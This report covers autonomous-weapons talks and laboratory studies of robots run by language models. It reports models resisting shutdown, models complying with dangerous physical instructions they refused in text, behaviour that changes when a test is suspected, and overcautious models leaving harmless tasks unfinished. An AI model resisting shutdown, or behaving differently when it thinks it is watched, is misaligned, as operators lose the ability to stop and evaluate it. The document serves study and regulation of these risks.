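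About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Decisions require consensus, so one country can block the rest. Russia's procedural objections also forced several meetings to be cancelled, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" because countries had at least agreed to draft something. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

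Most of the debate over autonomous weapons concerns weapons that select targets as their makers intended. The ICRC's proposal to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons comes closest to addressing the risk that a weapon acts against its operators, because a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict might also endanger its own side. The proposal would need a test for unpredictability, and the experts will have to decide what evidence an army must produce and who may see it.

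### Whether secrecy justifies acting on weaker evidence

Supporters of early action can argue that the usual standard of proof is impossible to meet. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that public information does not always establish how far humans were involved in a particular attack. The army that launched the weapon has the logs, and the people it struck may be dead. The Pentagon has said little about how it applies Directive 3000.09 to specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine without publishing it. Bloomberg obtained the text, which envisions systems where AI "initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official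 replied that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, but outsiders cannot check this.

If regulators wait for proof that only the military can supply, the military can keep them from acting by withholding it. European product liability law avoids a similar problem by presuming a defect when a company withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose. If regulators applied the same reasoning to weapons, they would resolve doubts about a weapon's behavior against an army that refused to show its logs.

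The opposing argument is that armies have good reasons for secrecy even when their weapons work perfectly, since an enemy who knows how a drone recognises a tank can disguise the tank. An army's refusal to release records is therefore poor evidence of a hidden failure. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 5% chance that a weapon acted against its operator, and that the army would withhold the records in 95% of such cases and 90% of all others. A refusal would raise the probability only to about 5.3%. The argument applies less to a company that disobeys a court order, because the court has already decided that the evidence is relevant and can protect the company's secrets.

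The three reports also show how easily weak evidence can mislead. A regulator who acted on the first account of Hamilton's speech would have been responding to a test that never took place, and new software for the gun at Lohatla would not have fixed its mechanical weakness. Such mistakes also make it easier for governments to dismiss better-founded warnings.

Secrecy justifies demanding access and taking temporary precautions, but it is weak evidence for any particular account of what happened. South Africa's halt to firing was justified before anyone knew the cause, because the danger was serious and the army could resume firing later. A permanent ban needs a stronger basis, though not necessarily an incident. Governments can prohibit weapons that attack people without human control because of what those weapons are designed to do, as many supporters of a treaty argue. But showing that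 weapons are already acting against their operators' commands requires records of actual events. Inspectors with security clearance could examine such records without publishing them, much as the GAO questioned officials inside military projects that the public knows little about.

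## Laboratory trials of robots controlled by language models

Colonel Hamilton's drone experiment never took place, but researchers have since run many experiments on robots controlled by language models, the software behind chatbots. The best-known is a 2026 demonstration by Palisade Research, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, in which a language model controlling a robot dog acted to prevent its shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones (95% intervals of roughly 11–60% and 42–62%). The intervals account only for chance variation between repeats of the same trial, so another robot, task or set of instructions could produce a rate outside them.

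### What a staged test can contribute

A published result like this matters most for foreseeability. A manufacturer that builds a similar model into a robot will later struggle to argue that no careful company would have expected the robot to resist a stop command. In the EU, the result would also weaken the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. An authority relying on the precautionary principle could cite it as evidence that the risk is more than conjecture.

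Staged tests are much less useful for explaining a particular injury. Michael Barr's team showed that a Camry could speed up when one of its software tasks stopped, but the jury still had to decide what had happened on an Oklahoma exit ramp. Staged tests also show only that a behaviour can happen, not how often it does, so an American agency that must estimate the likelihood of harm would need other data as well.

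### Was the model confused about its instructions?

Before the robot-dog demonstration, Palisade had reported similar behaviour in software. Models were solving maths problems when a message warned them that the computer would shut down before they could finish. Some interfered with the shutdown. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argues that the models had received two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, without being told which took priority.

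The researchers tested this by varying the instructions given to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each version. When the instructions did not mention a shutdown in advance, the model complied immediately in only 7% of runs. Any other action counted as non-compliance, even trying to hand in its answers early. Compliance rose to 84% when the instructions warned that a shutdown might come and said the model should allow it. It reached 100% when they put the shutdown above everything else and explained which command to issue, and it stayed there even when the message added that a newer model would replace this one. By the rule of three, 1,000 runs without a failure put the failure rate for that exact wording below about 0.3%.

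The model's written reasoning also suggested that it was treating the shutdown as a puzzle. In a third of the non-compliant runs without the advance warning, and in 89% of those with it, the reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge.

Google DeepMind concluded that the experiment provides little evidence of a drive for self-preservation, though it does not rule one out. The robot-dog result is compatible with this view. In simulation, explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it. In the software tests, some clear-sounding instructions worked much better than others.

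### How far the evidence reaches

The philosopher David Thorstad asks whether such experiments support a much larger claim, that people could not shut down an AI system that was about to cause a catastrophe for all humanity. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, concentrates on Palisade's main software study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers more than 100,000 trials of 13 models. He accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations but gives four reasons not to infer much more:

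- The task involved no serious harm, so it does not show what a model would do if continuing would hurt people.
- It was a single study of a single task.
- Most of the resistance that remained after clear instructions came from one model, xAI's Grok 4.
- The DeepMind wording eliminated the resistance in the three models that its researchers tested.

The third reason is weaker than it looks. Thorstad cites results from trials in which the instruction to allow shutdown was in the user's message. Models obeyed it less often when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer supplies before the user's first message. With the instruction in the system prompt, OpenAI's o4-mini resisted shutdown in 23.4% of Palisade's runs, according to a replication published by BlueDot, which runs AI safety projects. A robot manufacturer would probably put its safety rules in the system prompt.

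His first two reasons also apply to the robot dog, but a regulator of robots only needs to show that a worker's stop command might fail while an arm is moving towards her, not that a machine would resist shutdown during a catastrophe.

### A misread instruction is still a hazard

Google DeepMind describes the results as evidence of "accident risk", meaning harm that neither the user nor the model intended. One reader who commented on the post compared the model to someone taking a maths quiz who has been told to let go of the pen if anybody tries to take it, but hides it instead. Another argued that staying switched on helps with almost any task, so developers would have to keep adding instructions to block unwanted shortcuts. One of the researchers replied that if plain instructions can settle what takes priority, the problem is much easier to solve than if the model had a lasting goal of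 its own.

For robot safety, the reply about accidents is persuasive, because a robot can decide against its operator without having a motive. A robot that keeps working because its instructions never ranked "stop" above "finish" has the same flaw as the warehouse planner that put a delivery first. EU law forbids anything that prevents a machine from stopping after a stop command, whatever the reason. The person pressing the stop button usually did not write the instructions and has no chance to clarify them.

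The right fix depends on the cause. If the only problem is ambiguous instructions, clearer instructions and tests of different wordings may be enough. If the model has learned a more general tendency to prevent interruptions to its task, new wording may correct its behavior in one situation but not in others. A separate emergency-stop circuit would help in either case.

### Unsafe instructions and hidden dangers

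Other evaluations test for the opposite failure, in which a robot obeys an instruction that would hurt someone. This is only partly an autonomy risk, because a person gave the command. But someone who says "put the can on the burner" may not have noticed that the can is pressurised, and the controller still determines whether the robot goes ahead.

Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) used that instruction in one of the five unsafe tasks in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*. Another task was putting a screwdriver into a toaster. They first asked seven models for help in text, then let the models control a two-armed robot in simulation, and finally ran six of them for 864 trials on a real robot. The models refused 73% of the requests in text but only 19% when they controlled the simulated robot's grippers using camera images. On the real robot, the models refused in 18% of the 612 trials with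 gripper control and in 41% of the 252 trials in which three of them controlled the joints directly.

Missing information cannot explain the whole drop in refusals. When Sun and colleagues listed the objects in the scene, models answering in text refused 172 of 210 requests involving the burner, the toaster or a lithium power bank in water. With the same list, models controlling the simulated robot refused none. Most of the refusals with gripper control on the real robot were of a request to stab a doll, which would have hurt nobody. Without that task, the refusal rate falls to about 8%. The study used only one wording for each task, so the exact percentages may not hold for other requests.

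*Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (Grover, 2026) reports a smaller test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled a cheap robot arm. One of the three harmful instructions was to put a knife in a toy basket. The model attempted the harmful action in all 15 trials and completed it in four; the other attempts failed because the arm handled the objects badly. When asked beforehand, with the same camera images, whether it would carry out the instruction, the model declined all 15 times. It accepted all 15 harmless alternatives.

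The control software may explain the difference. It repeatedly prompted the model for the next movement towards the goal, and the model could give up only by choosing an option for goals that "cannot be achieved". Asking the safety question before the first movement is therefore a promising and simple remedy, but Grover tested it only on recorded images, not in a running robot. He presents the results as evidence that the effect exists, "not precise rates".

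*SayDo* (Alt, 2026), the largest of the three evaluations, tested six models on 11 laboratory and household tasks in which the instruction sounds harmless but the surroundings make it dangerous to carry out. In one task, the model must clear a knife off a board when the only free space is a child's toy box. The 11,480 trials included harmless versions of each task and ranged from text questions to control of a simulated arm. None used a physical robot. The models chose the dangerous action in 14% of hazardous trials in text and 47% with the simulated arm. In 73% of the trials where a model chose the dangerous action, its output had flagged the hazard beforehand.

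The increase came from the three models whose developers publish their trained networks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% to 80%. The two OpenAI models stayed at or below 10%, but they left 20% and 28% of the harmless tasks unfinished when they controlled a robot step by step, either through text alone or with the simulated arm. Simulator problems caused some of these failures, and in others the robot stopped to ask about harmless liquids. A regulator that scored robots only on refusals would favour machines that often fail to do what their operators ask.

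### One model, very different scores

GPT-6 Astra attempted every harmful task in Grover's trials but was one of the two safest models in Alt's. The two sets of trials used different tasks and different ways of controlling the robot. Alt let the models call ready-made skills such as "pick" and "place", speak to the operator and stop at any point. In Grover's trials, the models controlled a robot arm by sending it joint positions, and the software had no option for declining on safety grounds. Nobody has tested which of these differences caused the different results.

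A safety score therefore applies to a model together with its control software, instructions and task. Neither a manufacturer nor an injured owner could rely on GPT-6 Astra's score in one system to show that a humanoid using the same model is safe or defective.

### Making the trials usable as evidence

Independent replication would help most where only one group has reported a result. In one small replication, a BlueDot project, a participant spent a week repeating Palisade's software experiment on o4-mini. With 100 runs per version, the participant found about 15% resistance, which fell to zero with DeepMind's wording. The three robot evaluations are not fully independent, because all of them used control software from Robocurve, the company that employs five of the seven people who wrote *Refuses in Chat*. Alt also adapted one task from each of the other two evaluations. However, he ran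 an earlier version of his test on DeepSeek's model with software he had built himself, and the results were similar.

Laboratories with no stake in a product should also repeat its manufacturer's tests. For example, Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that its model stops a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and lets it resume work only once the area is clear.

The trial should also use the hardware and software that customers will have, including any force limits and separate stop circuits, because a model that resists shutdown in a test may be unable to keep the finished robot running. Testers need to record the software version, because a developer that runs the model on its own servers can change it without touching the robot.

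Realistic instructions are harder to produce. Testers could base scenarios on real accidents, as *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) did with hospital injury reports. They could then try several ordinary wordings of each request. They should also test what the robot does when nobody has given it an instruction. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) argues that a robot should stay still by default.

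A model may also behave differently if its input looks like a test, which can make it seem safer or more dangerous than it is. In Alt's trials, DeepSeek's model chose the dangerous action 24% of the time when its reasoning mentioned a possible test and 39% of the time when it did not. *Cinci modele de inteligență artificială au primit un robot* (2026), a Romanian news article, describes a simulation in which GPT-5.6 controlled an armed delivery robot. The model shot an attacker in 7 of 10 runs, but in 1 of 10 when told that the scene was simulated. In the shutdown experiments, however, models may have resisted more because they treated the situation as a puzzle. A regulator therefore cannot correct for this bias by raising or lowering every score.

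Publishing failed and inconvenient trials lets others check how much they affect the result. Robocurve released logs and video of all 300 trials in an earlier round of its tests, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*. The arm had overheated in 25 of those trials. Excluding them raised GPT-6 Astra's completion rate for the tasks it attempted only slightly, from 61.9% to 64.5%. Readers also need to know about abandoned set-ups, because a laboratory that tried 20 and published only the most alarming one would mislead them even if every number were correct.

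Finally, a regulator needs to estimate how often robots in use meet the tested situation. Suppose a household robot receives 5,000 instructions a year and takes the dangerous action in 47% of hazardous situations, the average for the simulated arm. If one instruction in 1,000 involves a hidden hazard, the robot will take about 2.4 dangerous actions a year. If one in a million does, a fleet of 10,000 robots will take about 24 a year. Only some of these actions would injure anyone. For the robot-dog result, the regulator needs to estimate how often people stop a robot in the middle of a task without using a hard-wired switch. Manufacturers could estimate both figures from the logs of robots already in use.
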